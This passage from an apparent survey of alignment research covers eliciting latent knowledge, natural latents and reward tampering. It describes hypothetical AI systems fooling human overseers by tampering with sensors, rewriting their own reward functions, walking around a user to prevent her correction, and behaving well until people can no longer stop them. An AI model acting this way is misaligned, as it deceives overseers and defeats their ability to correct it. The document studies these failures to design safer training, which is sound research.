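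Demski uses depression to illustrate the mismatch of ontologies. People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, but many psychologists regard it as a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models all these phenomena in detail and has no variable for depression. People want it to eliminate depression but can't understand its model. The system shouldn't aim to convince them that it has cured depression. It also shouldn't use their cruder model, because its treatments would then be worse.

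Wentworth proposed translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, just as someone may search for a sister who doesn't exist. He would instead use people's own standards of accuracy. A patient can trust a psychiatrist with an outstanding research record to judge her depression better than she can, even if she doesn't understand the psychiatrist's theory. Similarly, a system should use models that people believe track the actual level of depression. It isn't enough for the system's estimates to match people's own, since the system could make them match by deceiving people.

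This standard defines a goal for a system whose world-model is better than ours. But it relies on people's judgement of which systems to trust, and a system could influence that judgement too. Demski suggests that people could inspect a system's design for signs that it is trying to fool them, but a large neural network is harder to inspect than a psychiatrist's credentials.

Demski also gives a harder version of the ghost example. If someone merely cares about ghosts and already knows how her values would change if she learned there are none, a system can follow those changed values. But suppose her whole morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, rests on making her ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that ghosts don't exist, she might keep the moral rules, drop everything the ghosts had justified, or try to work out which rules she would have accepted anyway. If she wouldn't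 trust her own first reaction, a system can't determine which values to follow by predicting it.

### Whether the concept is missing or only hard to point to

One commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that the right variables would be hard to find. The commenter argued that a very capable AI system will probably understand what people mean by English words, so designers can find the corresponding concept by describing it in English.

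Wentworth replied that understanding what people mean is not enough. Suppose training rewards a system when a person presses a button, and she promises to press it in return for a fusion power generator design. The system may know exactly what she means and still deliver a design with harmful side effects that she will notice only after pressing the button. The training signal has to refer to what she means, not just to the words she uses.

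The commenter thought this was a different problem about motivation. An alien might come to share our concept of happiness after a long conversation and still not care whether people are happy. Wentworth answered that a matching concept makes it possible in principle to point to what someone means, but designers still need a way to identify that concept before they can build a feedback signal around it. Another commenter questioned whether the concepts would match. A system's concept of a fusion generator might cover the most efficient ways to produce fusion and leave out safety features that people take for granted.

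Language models now use everyday words well enough that they seem less likely to lack concepts for ordinary objects. Their fluency is weaker evidence about the pointing problem. A model that correctly answers questions about diamonds could be using either its representation of diamonds or its prediction of what a person would say, and these give different answers only when the person is mistaken.

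### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) turned this ambiguity into a training problem. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In the example, an AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of what the camera will record next. People judge whether these predicted videos look good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure looks for actions whose predicted video the second model rates as good. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might replace the diamond with a fake or make the camera show an old recording.

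If the predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, its calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by training a reporter, an additional part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, so the designers train the reporter on those situations and hope that it answers honestly in the others.

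To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayesian network. The human's network might have a variable for the location of the diamond, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's might have a variable for what is at each point in space. A reporter can then answer in two ways. A direct translator checks where the predictor's variables place the diamond and converts the result into the human's terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video alone.

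| Situation | Correct answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows a theft | No | No | No |
| A theft leaves no sign a person could notice | No | No | Yes |

Training examples come only from the first two rows, because nobody can label the third correctly. Both reporters get every example right, so the data can't distinguish them. As with the labelled strawberries, even one label that reflects a person's mistaken belief would make the human simulator fit the data better. If training produced that reporter, the search procedure could get a "yes" by fooling people.

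### Two training strategies and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues examine proposals by imagining a contest. A builder suggests a training strategy, and a breaker looks for a conceivable case, however unlikely, in which it produces a dishonest reporter. The researchers chose this standard because they worry that methods that work on today's systems might fail soon after systems surpass human abilities.

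One of the builder's strategies is to get correct labels for situations that would fool an observer. A trusted person operates the vault's machinery, tries to deceive the people watching the video, and labels the result herself. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of three and exploits one. An observer checks for three others, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training, while a direct translator gets it right.

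The breaker responds with a better simulator, a reporter that still reasons with human concepts but uses them more thoroughly than any actual observer. It checks all hundred weaknesses and finds number 9, so its answers in training are as good as the direct translator's. After training, the system discovers that certain harmless-looking conditions corrupt the camera's memory because of a property of transistors that no human understands. The improved simulator can't represent this attack, so it reports that the diamond is safe.

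The designers could use AI assistants to teach people about transistors first. But training a network to make good predictions may take much less computing power than producing explanations that people can understand. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes little more computing power than training the system without it, since developers might otherwise not use it. They also consider letting an algorithm search for the changes to a person's world-model that would most improve her predictions. The best model might have no variable for diamonds, in which case she could use it to label only the video, and the problem of ontology identification would return.

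In the other strategy, which doesn't need better labels, the designers could penalize a reporter for using results that the predictor computes late, and for doing too much computation of its own. A predictor that simulates events in order computes that a robber takes the diamond before it computes every detail of the final video. A direct translator can answer as soon as the theft occurs in the simulation, but a human simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the video will contain a clue, such as a fake screen that later tears.

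In the breaker's example, a robber tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once he has tampered successfully, the predictor can already infer that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will take it. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can infer either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. If this shortcut ever helps during training, the penalty favors a dishonest reporter.

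In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions worth $274,000 in total. One winning proposal resembles the slow map of Taylor and colleagues. In a series of thefts, the robber might raise a screen in front of the camera in one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until the movement falls entirely between two frames. The events in the vault hardly change from one theft to the next, so a direct translator's answers hardly change either. A human simulator's answer switches abruptly from "the diamond is gone" to "the diamond is safe" once the screen moves too fast to see. The designers could penalize such jumps.

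That penalty needs a measure of how similar two situations are. If the measure compares the predictor's internal states, it can fail when the predictor stores its model as something like a list of sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence then changes the internal state slightly but greatly changes the situation it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also change sharply. ARC found no definition of continuity that avoided this problem.

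These counterexamples show that the strategies aren't guaranteed to work, but not that any of them would fail on an actual network. Christiano and colleagues allowed that clever training data might still make honest translation take less computation than any other way of answering. A designer choosing a method today also needs evidence about how likely each failure is, which the contest was not meant to provide.

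### Whether automatic identification would prove too much

Some researchers who responded to ARC argued that nobody should expect a fully automatic solution. They considered a procedure that takes a finite set of labelled easy cases and returns a reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the vault. The procedure must guarantee that the reporter never says "yes" when the correct answer is "no", although it may wrongly say "no", and that it correctly says "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

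Such a procedure could enlarge its own training data. Let $B_0$ be the easy cases where the answer is "yes", and $B_1$ the cases where the new reporter outputs "yes". Neither set contains a mistake, so their union $B_0 \cup B_1$ doesn't either. The designers can add the new cases to the easy set, train another predictor on different sensor data and run the procedure again. If they can always find a predictor whose calculations help with another case, the process can stop only when it answers every case correctly.

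The critics find this suspicious because some cases call for a judgement about values. Suppose a surgical robot turns someone's dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its mirrored molecules can't use any food on Earth. Calling this dog "healthy" would be dangerous, whereas a mirror-image diamond is as good as the original. An algorithm would have to know what people want from dogs and diamonds to treat the two cases differently. The training data contained only answers to factual questions, so the critics ask where the algorithm could have learned this. They add that an algorithm that stops extending concepts before it reaches the strange cases would also need to know people's values, to recognize where an extension starts to matter.

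One reply is that the information comes from the assumptions, because assuming that a question has a correct answer in every case, and that a procedure can keep extending its answers without error, already assumes most of the result. Another reply is that the question needn't have an answer in every case. If the diamond has been ground to dust, a reporter can say that the case is ambiguous, and the system can choose a plan that leaves the diamond whole. Christiano and colleagues similarly count only unambiguously wrong answers to straightforward questions as failures. Many thefts that no human could detect are still unambiguous, so wrong answers about them would count.

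The repeated procedure may also never reach the strange cases. Suppose there are infinitely many cases and the first round adds a tenth of them, the second a twentieth, and each later round half as much as the one before. The reporter improves every round, but the additions never total more than a fifth of all cases. The critics acknowledge that they have neither proved that the process reaches its end point nor found a formal contradiction. Their argument is convincing against a method that is supposed to extend any human concept to any situation, but much weaker against a reporter that only has to detect a stolen diamond.

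### Experiments with language models

Roger and colleagues built measurement-tampering benchmarks that include a version of the guarded-diamond problem with known answers. They assembled the vault programs from 29 easy and 76 hard action templates, and used only the easy templates for the trusted programs. Among the untrusted programs whose measurements are all positive, four have a real diamond for every one that doesn't.

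Roger and colleagues score a detection technique by the probability that it rates a program with a real diamond higher than one in which tampering made every measurement positive. Random guessing scores 50 per cent. So does a classifier that has learned only whether the measurements look good, because it rates both programs the same. The score therefore distinguishes something like a direct translator from something like a human simulator.

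However, the test doesn't distinguish a detector of diamonds from a detector of tampering, because it excludes programs in which the diamond is safe but some measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. Roger and colleagues left these out because either kind of detector could remove a system's incentive to tamper. The choice makes sense for that purpose, but a high score doesn't show that a technique has found the concept of a diamond in the network.

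Their stories about an AI system with a profit target are harder to classify by style alone. Of 3825 training stories, 11 per cent are trusted, 16 per cent describe real success with positive measurements, and 13 per cent describe successful deception. Some untrusted stories involve hacking or forgery that actually makes money, and in others an outsider tries to make the system look less successful than it is. GPT-4 produced the correct labels by answering whether the company would have the money, so this dataset tests whether a technique can recover GPT-4's judgement, not a fact about the world.

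In 2023 Alex Mallen and colleagues trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in the prompt. Simple classifiers on the models' middle layers could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. This is encouraging for designers who want to find information that doesn't appear in a network's output. But the researchers could check every answer, and the classifiers detected concepts that people and the models already shared.

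### When two models must share a concept

A system with a very different ontology might not have the concept that a classifier is meant to detect. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that a second agent's model contains the first agent's concept, whatever that model's internal structure.

They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable quantities, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each explains the connection between these quantities with a latent variable of their own. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

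- **Mediation:** once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so neither provides further information about the other.
- **Redundancy:** either quantity alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$.

For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be photographs of the same room from opposite ends. Both clearly show whether the lamp is on, and their other details are unrelated, so "the lamp is on" is a natural latent. Bob might use a variable with eight values that mean nothing to Alice, but if it explains the connection between the photographs, each value must determine whether the lamp is on. If some value left the lamp's state uncertain, one photograph would still provide information about the other even when that value was known.

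Wentworth and Lorell prove in general that if Bob's variable satisfies mediation, Alice's natural latent is a function of it. They also prove the converse, that only a natural latent has this guarantee. Suppose Alice's variable also records the colour of a vase that appears only in the first photograph. It still satisfies mediation, but Bob may use the second photograph itself as his latent variable, and he can't recover the vase's colour from that. Alice's variable must therefore depend only on what both photographs reveal.

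The theorems also hold approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. Error in redundancy is measured by the entropy $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$, the uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing $X_i$. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1000 flips. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since it is the only connection between the batches. Whether most flips came up heads is nearly redundant, because the majority is usually the same in both batches. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the majorities differ only about 1.8 per cent of the time. As the theorem predicts, someone who knows the bias can predict which side will come up more often and be wrong only about 1.3 per cent of the time.

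Their main physical example is a gas at thermal equilibrium. Well-separated regions of the gas have the same temperature, so it can be measured from any one of them, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the regions are independent. For neural networks, they offer indirect evidence. Networks contain many structures that people can interpret, researchers have successfully merged parts of different networks, and a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggests that modern networks largely converge on common representations. This evidence supports the idea that different learners often arrive at similar concepts, but it doesn't establish that any particular concept in a network satisfies mediation and redundancy.

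The theorem also establishes only that some function connects the two variables, so Alice still has to find which of Bob's eight values mean that the lamp is on. A few labelled photographs would be enough for eight values, but in a large network, labelled examples may again fit both the intended concept and a person's beliefs about it.

The redundancy condition creates a further difficulty for environmental goals. Suppose $X_1$ is what a camera records and $X_2$ is what a scale records. A natural latent must be a function of the camera's recording alone, so it takes the same value for a real diamond and for a fake that looks identical. A latent could distinguish the two only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ were parts of the world, such as the atoms in two regions of the crystal, instead of sensor readings. The theorem then applies only if the human and the system already agree on what those parts are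 and on the probability of each of their possible states.

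## Tampering with the reward function

Even if designers find the concept of a diamond in a system's world-model and write a correct reward function around it, the function is still a program on a computer, and the system may be able to change it. An agent that maximizes whatever number the program outputs can then gain by rewriting the program. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021; first version by Everitt and Hutter, 2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues ask which kinds of agent have a reason to do this. They look for designs that remain safe however capable the agent becomes, so the designs can't depend on the agent failing to notice an opportunity to tamper.

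### Causal influence diagrams

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of a decision problem. A square node represents a decision, and a diamond represents a utility that the agent tries to maximize. Circles, called chance nodes, represent everything else that can vary. An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that one thing can causally affect another. An arrow into a square, called an information link, means that the agent knows the value of the earlier node when it makes the decision. The arrows never form a loop.

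Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that recommends posts. The designers want it to earn clicks by matching posts to each user's interests, but they don't want it to polarize users so that their clicks become more predictable. The decision is which posts to show, and the utility is the number of clicks. Posts affect clicks directly, and they also affect them through the user's opinions:

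$$\text{posts} \rightarrow \text{opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}.$$

An instrumental goal is something an agent would bring about because it leads to more utility. Changing opinions can be an instrumental goal for this system only if the system can affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. In the diagram, opinions must therefore lie on a directed path, one that follows the arrows forward, from the decision to the utility. Influencing a node that isn't on such a path can't be an instrumental goal. The designers could remove the path by rewarding the clicks that a fixed model of the user's original opinions predicts, since new posts can't change what her opinions were.

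A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but a path in it doesn't prove that the goal is present. The arrow from opinions to clicks means only that clicks can depend on opinions. If users click on the same posts whatever their opinions, the system gains nothing by changing those opinions, even though the diagram is the same. For problems with a single decision, *Agent Incentives* proves that no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more, because wherever there is a path, the system does have the goal under some choice of probabilities and utilities.

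If every path from a node to a utility passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the node matters only because of what the agent learns from it, so the agent's only reason to influence it is to make it more informative. For example, a robot that reads a thermometer to decide whether to close a window might clean the thermometer but gains nothing by warming it.

### Two kinds of tampering, and gaming

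Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers want, from the implemented reward function, the program or mechanism that computes the reward. The implemented function is part of a reward process, which also includes whatever collects the function's input and often a way for a user to update the function. Reward tampering occurs when the agent improperly influences this process.

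In reward-function tampering, the agent improperly influences the implemented reward function or the feedback that trains it. The user expects the implemented function to eventually match the intended one if some conditions hold. For example, she may assume that the agent will not edit the code or avoid her corrections. The agent tampers if it influences the function by violating one of these conditions.

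In reward-input tampering, the agent distorts the information that the reward function receives about the world, without changing the function itself. The agent changes the relationship between this input and the features that matter for the task more than the designers intended to allow. For example, taping a picture to a camera's lens is tampering, although turning the camera is usually acceptable.

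Suppose a self-driving car earns its reward by reaching a destination. If it writes its own software update and installs a reward function that always outputs the maximum, it tampers with the reward function. If it exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, it tampers with the reward function's input. If the designers instead reward the car for each kilometre it drives and it drives in circles, this is specification gaming rather than tampering, so protecting the code and the GPS receiver would not help.

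An agent may not need special access to reach its reward function. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. Whether an act counts as tampering depends on more than the physical facts. Everitt and colleagues point out that someone has to specify which part of the environment is the reward function and which conditions the user relies on. An ordinary list of states, actions and rewards doesn't include this.

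### Rocks and diamonds

Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. The agent's reward at time $t$ is

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond},t}\,(\text{diamonds in goal area}) + \theta_{\text{rock},t}\,(\text{rocks in goal area}).$$

The implemented reward function consists of two values, $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$, each with its own tile on the grid. When the agent steps on one of these tiles, its value switches between −1 and +1. At first, the function wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user's tile, she corrects the function so that diamonds count +1 and rocks −1. She relies on the agent not to walk around her or step on the two value tiles.

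For example, suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and the agent has time to move all of them.

| Reward function | Value of a diamond | Value of a rock | Best contents of the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −1 | +1 | Two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Corrected by the user | +1 | −1 | One diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Tampered with | +1 | +1 | One diamond and two rocks | 3 | −1 |

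A standard reinforcement learner maximizes the reward it will observe, so it sets the reward values of both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. In the diagram, its first action can affect the next reward either through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, as the designers want, or through the reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function.

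Proving that it has this goal requires further assumptions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) assumes that an action called REWIRE fixes every future reward at $\bar r$, which is higher than any genuine reward. If the agent discounts each later step by a factor $\gamma$, rewiring is worth $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ in total. No plan that earns only genuine rewards can match this, so an optimal agent rewires its reward whenever it can.

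The prospect of tampering could also affect an agent's behaviour long before the tampering occurs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that if people would shut down an agent they caught tampering, the agent has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it.

### Judging the future by the current reward function

The designers can remove this incentive by changing which function scores the future. Write $\theta_t$ for the whole reward function in place at time $t$, and $S_t$ for the state of the world. At time $k$, a standard agent maximizes the expected value of $\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_t)$, which scores each future state with the function that will be in place then. A current-reward-function agent instead maximizes the expected value of

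$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t;\theta_k).$$

This agent scores every future state with its current reward function, which its next action can't change. In the table, the tampered outcome scores −1 + 2 = 1 under the initial function, while two rocks score 2, so the agent has no reason to change the value of a diamond. Everitt and colleagues say that Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose this approach, for agents that can rewrite all of their own code. Dewey's observation-utility agent avoids taking over its reward for the same reason.

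The user can still update the reward function, after which the agent's actions will serve a different goal. For example, the agent might move rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and compare agents that take it into account when planning with agents that don't.

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has later. It plans backwards from the last step, so each choice accounts for later ones. If the user corrects this agent, it will deliver a diamond, which its present function scores at −1. If it keeps its present function, it will deliver two rocks, which score 2. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the value tiles alone and gathers rocks. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an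 agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. By their definition, the agent still tampers here, because the user relied on it not to avoid her and it prevents her correction.

A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current reward function will determine all its future actions, even though this may be false. Later changes to the function then don't affect the value of its plan, so it has no instrumental goal to cause or prevent them. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same idea to make agents that people can safely interrupt. In the grid, the agent sets off towards the rocks, passes the user because she stands in its way, and gathers diamonds after she corrects it. This good result depends partly on the layout. The agent neither avoids nor seeks correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would go on gathering rocks.

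The result for the TI-considering agent needs three assumptions about the reward function. The first is that it is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent might change the function to convince them that it will cooperate. The second, which the TI-ignoring agent doesn't need, is that the function is uninformative about what will happen in the world. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent might make the change to see her reaction. The third is that the function is state-based, meaning that it scores the state of the world and not the reward function itself. If the designers add a bonus for every correction, hoping to make the agent more cooperative, the agent has a reason to provoke corrections it doesn't need.

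### Protecting a goal or accepting changes to it

A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents and intruders, but also from a user who is right to change it. A TI-ignoring agent lets the user correct its reward function, but has no reason to stop a stranger or a software fault from changing it. The TI-ignoring agent seems the better choice when the first reward function is probably wrong, provided that people can protect the function in some other way.

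Designers may make this choice without noticing. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA, an algorithm that learns the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best available action next, may be TI-ignoring.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) aims to get an agent to accept changes that arrive through designated channels without giving it a reason to change its own goal. In one example, an agent has to reach a target by crossing a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables these requests. Suppose the original goal gives a value of 10 to going straight to the target and refusing any request, 8 to pressing the button first, and 5 to going straight there and accepting any request. If the designers forbid refusal, the agent presses the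 button. If they reward it enough for shutting down, it triggers requests on purpose.

Hudson gives the agent a free option to refuse, then rewards it as if it had refused even when it accepts:

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q_G(s,a_0) + \delta\,\mathbb{1}[i=1].$$

Here $a_0$ is an action with refusal, $a_1$ is the same action with acceptance, and $Q_G$ is the value under the original goal. The agent gets the small bonus $\delta$ only if it accepts. Going straight to the target and accepting now scores $10+\delta$, and pressing the button and accepting scores $8+\delta$. The agent also considers only its immediate reward, so it gains nothing by keeping its goal for later. Hudson proves that an agent with the new goal accepts updates without a loss of performance, provided that the original goal's survival has no value under that goal. The method doesn't discourage the agent from blocking updates when doing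 so doesn't lower its score, so designers have to make sure that interference always lowers it.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turns current-reward-function optimization into a practical training method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method trains one copy of the agent with that experience and another without it. It then scores both copies using the agent's current estimates of reward and value. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

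The seven test tasks included a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. The ordinary learners exploited the flaws in their rewards, while the new method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. But in rocks and diamonds, the agent using the new method had first trained in a version of the grid without the switch, so it already valued diamonds more than rocks. In another task, the method gave no protection without this kind of early training. In five tasks, freezing the reward model after the early training also matched the agent trained on the true reward, which suggests that much of the benefit came from good early data.

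The method doesn't resolve the conflict between protection and correction. Opryshko and colleagues acknowledge that a poor start can entrench bad preferences. An agent that first learned to value rocks might reject the experience that would correct it.

### Learning the intended reward function

An agent could plan for corrections without resisting them if its goal depended on something its actions can't change. In the direct learning design, the goal is the intended reward function, $\theta_*$. The agent doesn't know $\theta_*$ and can't alter it. It uses the user's corrections, choices or instructions as evidence about $\theta_*$, and this data affects its reward only by informing its later decisions. Under assumptions like the earlier three, the only instrumental goal the agent may have for the data is therefore to make the data more informative about $\theta_*$. In the grid, if the agent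 knows the user is trustworthy, it goes to her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It ignores sources it knows to be unreliable.

These assumptions can fail too. Suppose the user buys more equipment for an agent whenever she gives it a good review. The agent then has a reason to obtain good reviews even if they contain no information about what she wants.

This agent is also easy to program incorrectly. If it makes a best guess at $\theta_*$ from the data so far and scores all its plans with that guess, it becomes a TI-ignoring agent. To benefit from future learning, it has to score each possible future using what it would have learned by then, as the sandwich drone did.

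A more serious objection concerns the likelihood, the rule that gives the probability of the user's data for each possible $\theta_*$. The agent never observes $\theta_*$ or the true reward, so it can't learn this rule from experience, and the designer has to supply it. Suppose the agent considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be what the user wants, and the designer has specified that her typed messages are right 95 per cent of the time. If the agent accidentally drops a rock on the keyboard and this produces the message "rocks", it becomes 95 per cent confident that she wants rocks. Under a better likelihood, this message would carry no information and the agent would stay at 50 per cent, but the agent has no record of true rewards to show which rule is right. A bad likelihood can also make the agent dismiss a genuine correction.

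Everitt and colleagues mention a proposal to derive the likelihood by assuming that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuit of her goal. This assumption may fit her ordinary behaviour, but not data that the agent has corrupted.

An agent's desire for information can cause harm. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about her preferences. The agent is trying to learn the right goal, but nothing in the proof limits how it does so.

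### What the user would have wanted

Another design uses the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had behaved differently, which removes the need to specify the likelihood. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. An agent told to maximize the reward function that will be in an envelope in an hour can write that function itself. Doing so achieves nothing if the agent is instead told to maximize the function that would have been in the envelope if nobody had switched the agent on.

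A counterfactual-reward-function agent applies this idea with a fixed policy, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$, which the designers choose so that it would have little influence on the user. The agent predicts which reward function would have resulted from following $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ and chooses its real actions to earn reward under that function. In the grid, $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ might be to go to the user and stay there. If the agent has learned how she makes corrections, it can predict that she would reward diamonds, and it then gathers them. Under the original three assumptions, the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the implemented reward function is to make that function more informative about the counterfactual one.

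This agent can watch the user to learn how she makes corrections, as long as her behaviour follows stable rules that also hold in the imagined case. But it may ignore a correction that she would not have made under $\pi^{\text{safe}}$. Suppose the agent starts knocking over vases and she changes its reward function to penalize this. If $\pi^{\text{safe}}$ never moves near a vase, she would have had no reason to make the change, so the agent may ignore it.

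Both learning designs can need a lot of computation, but they let an agent prepare for several possible goals. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its goal will never change, so it might destroy diamonds that get in its way just before the user tells it to collect them. Everitt and colleagues suggest a combination in which an agent learns its goal by one of the learning methods but is TI-ignoring about changes to that method. If the learning went wrong, the user could replace the method and the agent would have no reason to stop her.

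### When an agent can choose what it learns

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines which reward function is correct. Direct learning and counterfactual reward functions both aim at this. Let $h$ be the complete record of an agent's actions and observations, and $\mu$ a possible environment. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a fixed rule $\eta$, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that

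$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions then affect what it concludes only by providing evidence about which environment it is in.

They also define a weaker condition. A process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy makes no difference, on average, to the reward function it expects to learn. Everitt and Hutter's restricted agent from 2016 satisfied a similar condition.

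In one example, a child decides on a career by asking one parent and accepting the answer. A child whose goal is to be a banker gets a reward of 10 for becoming one, while a child whose goal is to be a doctor gets only 1 for becoming one. If the parents always agree, the child discovers a fact by asking either of them, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable because the child can't make "banker" a more likely answer by choosing whom to ask. But the child's choice still influences the result whenever the parents disagree.

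An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in chess, and its goal is for that colour to win. Before the toss, the agent can change the process so that its goal will be for the other colour to win. Each goal has a probability of one half whether or not the agent does this, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

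A riggable process can even lead an agent to do something that is worse for every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother loses the child one point under both career goals. A child who knows what each parent will say still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process would lead an agent to make one under some reassignment of the process's reward functions.

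They tested the career example in a small grid, where the agent loses 0.1 reward with each step. A standard agent accepts the answer of whichever parent it reaches first. A counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would have given if it had gone straight to her, and the researchers count her answer as correct.

| What the parents will say | Reward the standard agent expects | Its reward under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
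|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, either career equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already expects, because only her actual answer can settle its goal. In the second, it avoids both parents. Until it asks, it gives each career a probability of $\tfrac12$, so it takes the banker's money and expects $\tfrac12 \times 10 - 0.1 = 4.9$. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer. The experiment shows these failures clearly, but the counterfactual agent has a built-in advantage, since the correct goal is defined as the one it tries to learn.

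Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. The designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, and also define what "asking" and "parent" refer to in the world. For example, if an agent's concept of its mother includes a convincing recording of her, a proof that it can't influence her answer doesn't help much.

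### Training objectives and learned goals

All these results describe what an agent would gain under a given objective. Everitt and colleagues say they consider only the training objective, not the goals that a trained network acquires. A network trained on a TI-ignoring objective could still learn a goal that gives it a reason to avoid correction, and the diagram of the objective would not show this.

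*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies the diagrams to a method that trains an agent to maximize only its immediate reward. An overseer adds approval for actions she expects to be useful later, so that the agent still makes progress on long tasks. An ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control current and future states and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that with their method, this incentive covers only the current state, its reward and the overseer's approval. The agent therefore gains nothing by disabling a safeguard now to collect reward later.

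The model can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. It also won't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer doesn't understand why the plan would work. Farquhar and colleagues add that removing the incentive to tamper doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a model might have acquired a character that leads it to tamper anyway.

Researchers have also used related causal models to define honesty, deception and manipulation, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) notes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extends causal influence diagrams to cover what developers can't observe and how circumstances may change after training. In its example, an AI system answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements,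 but the developers don't observe it directly. They can't check an answer about sunshine against the truth, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the training reward.

Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy can guarantee an honest agent if its feedback depends only on the agent's behaviour, even if all the feedback is correct. An honest agent and a dishonest one can behave identically throughout training, like the two reporters in the guarded-diamond example. The theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce either agent, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internal workings.

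## Tampering with what the reward function sees

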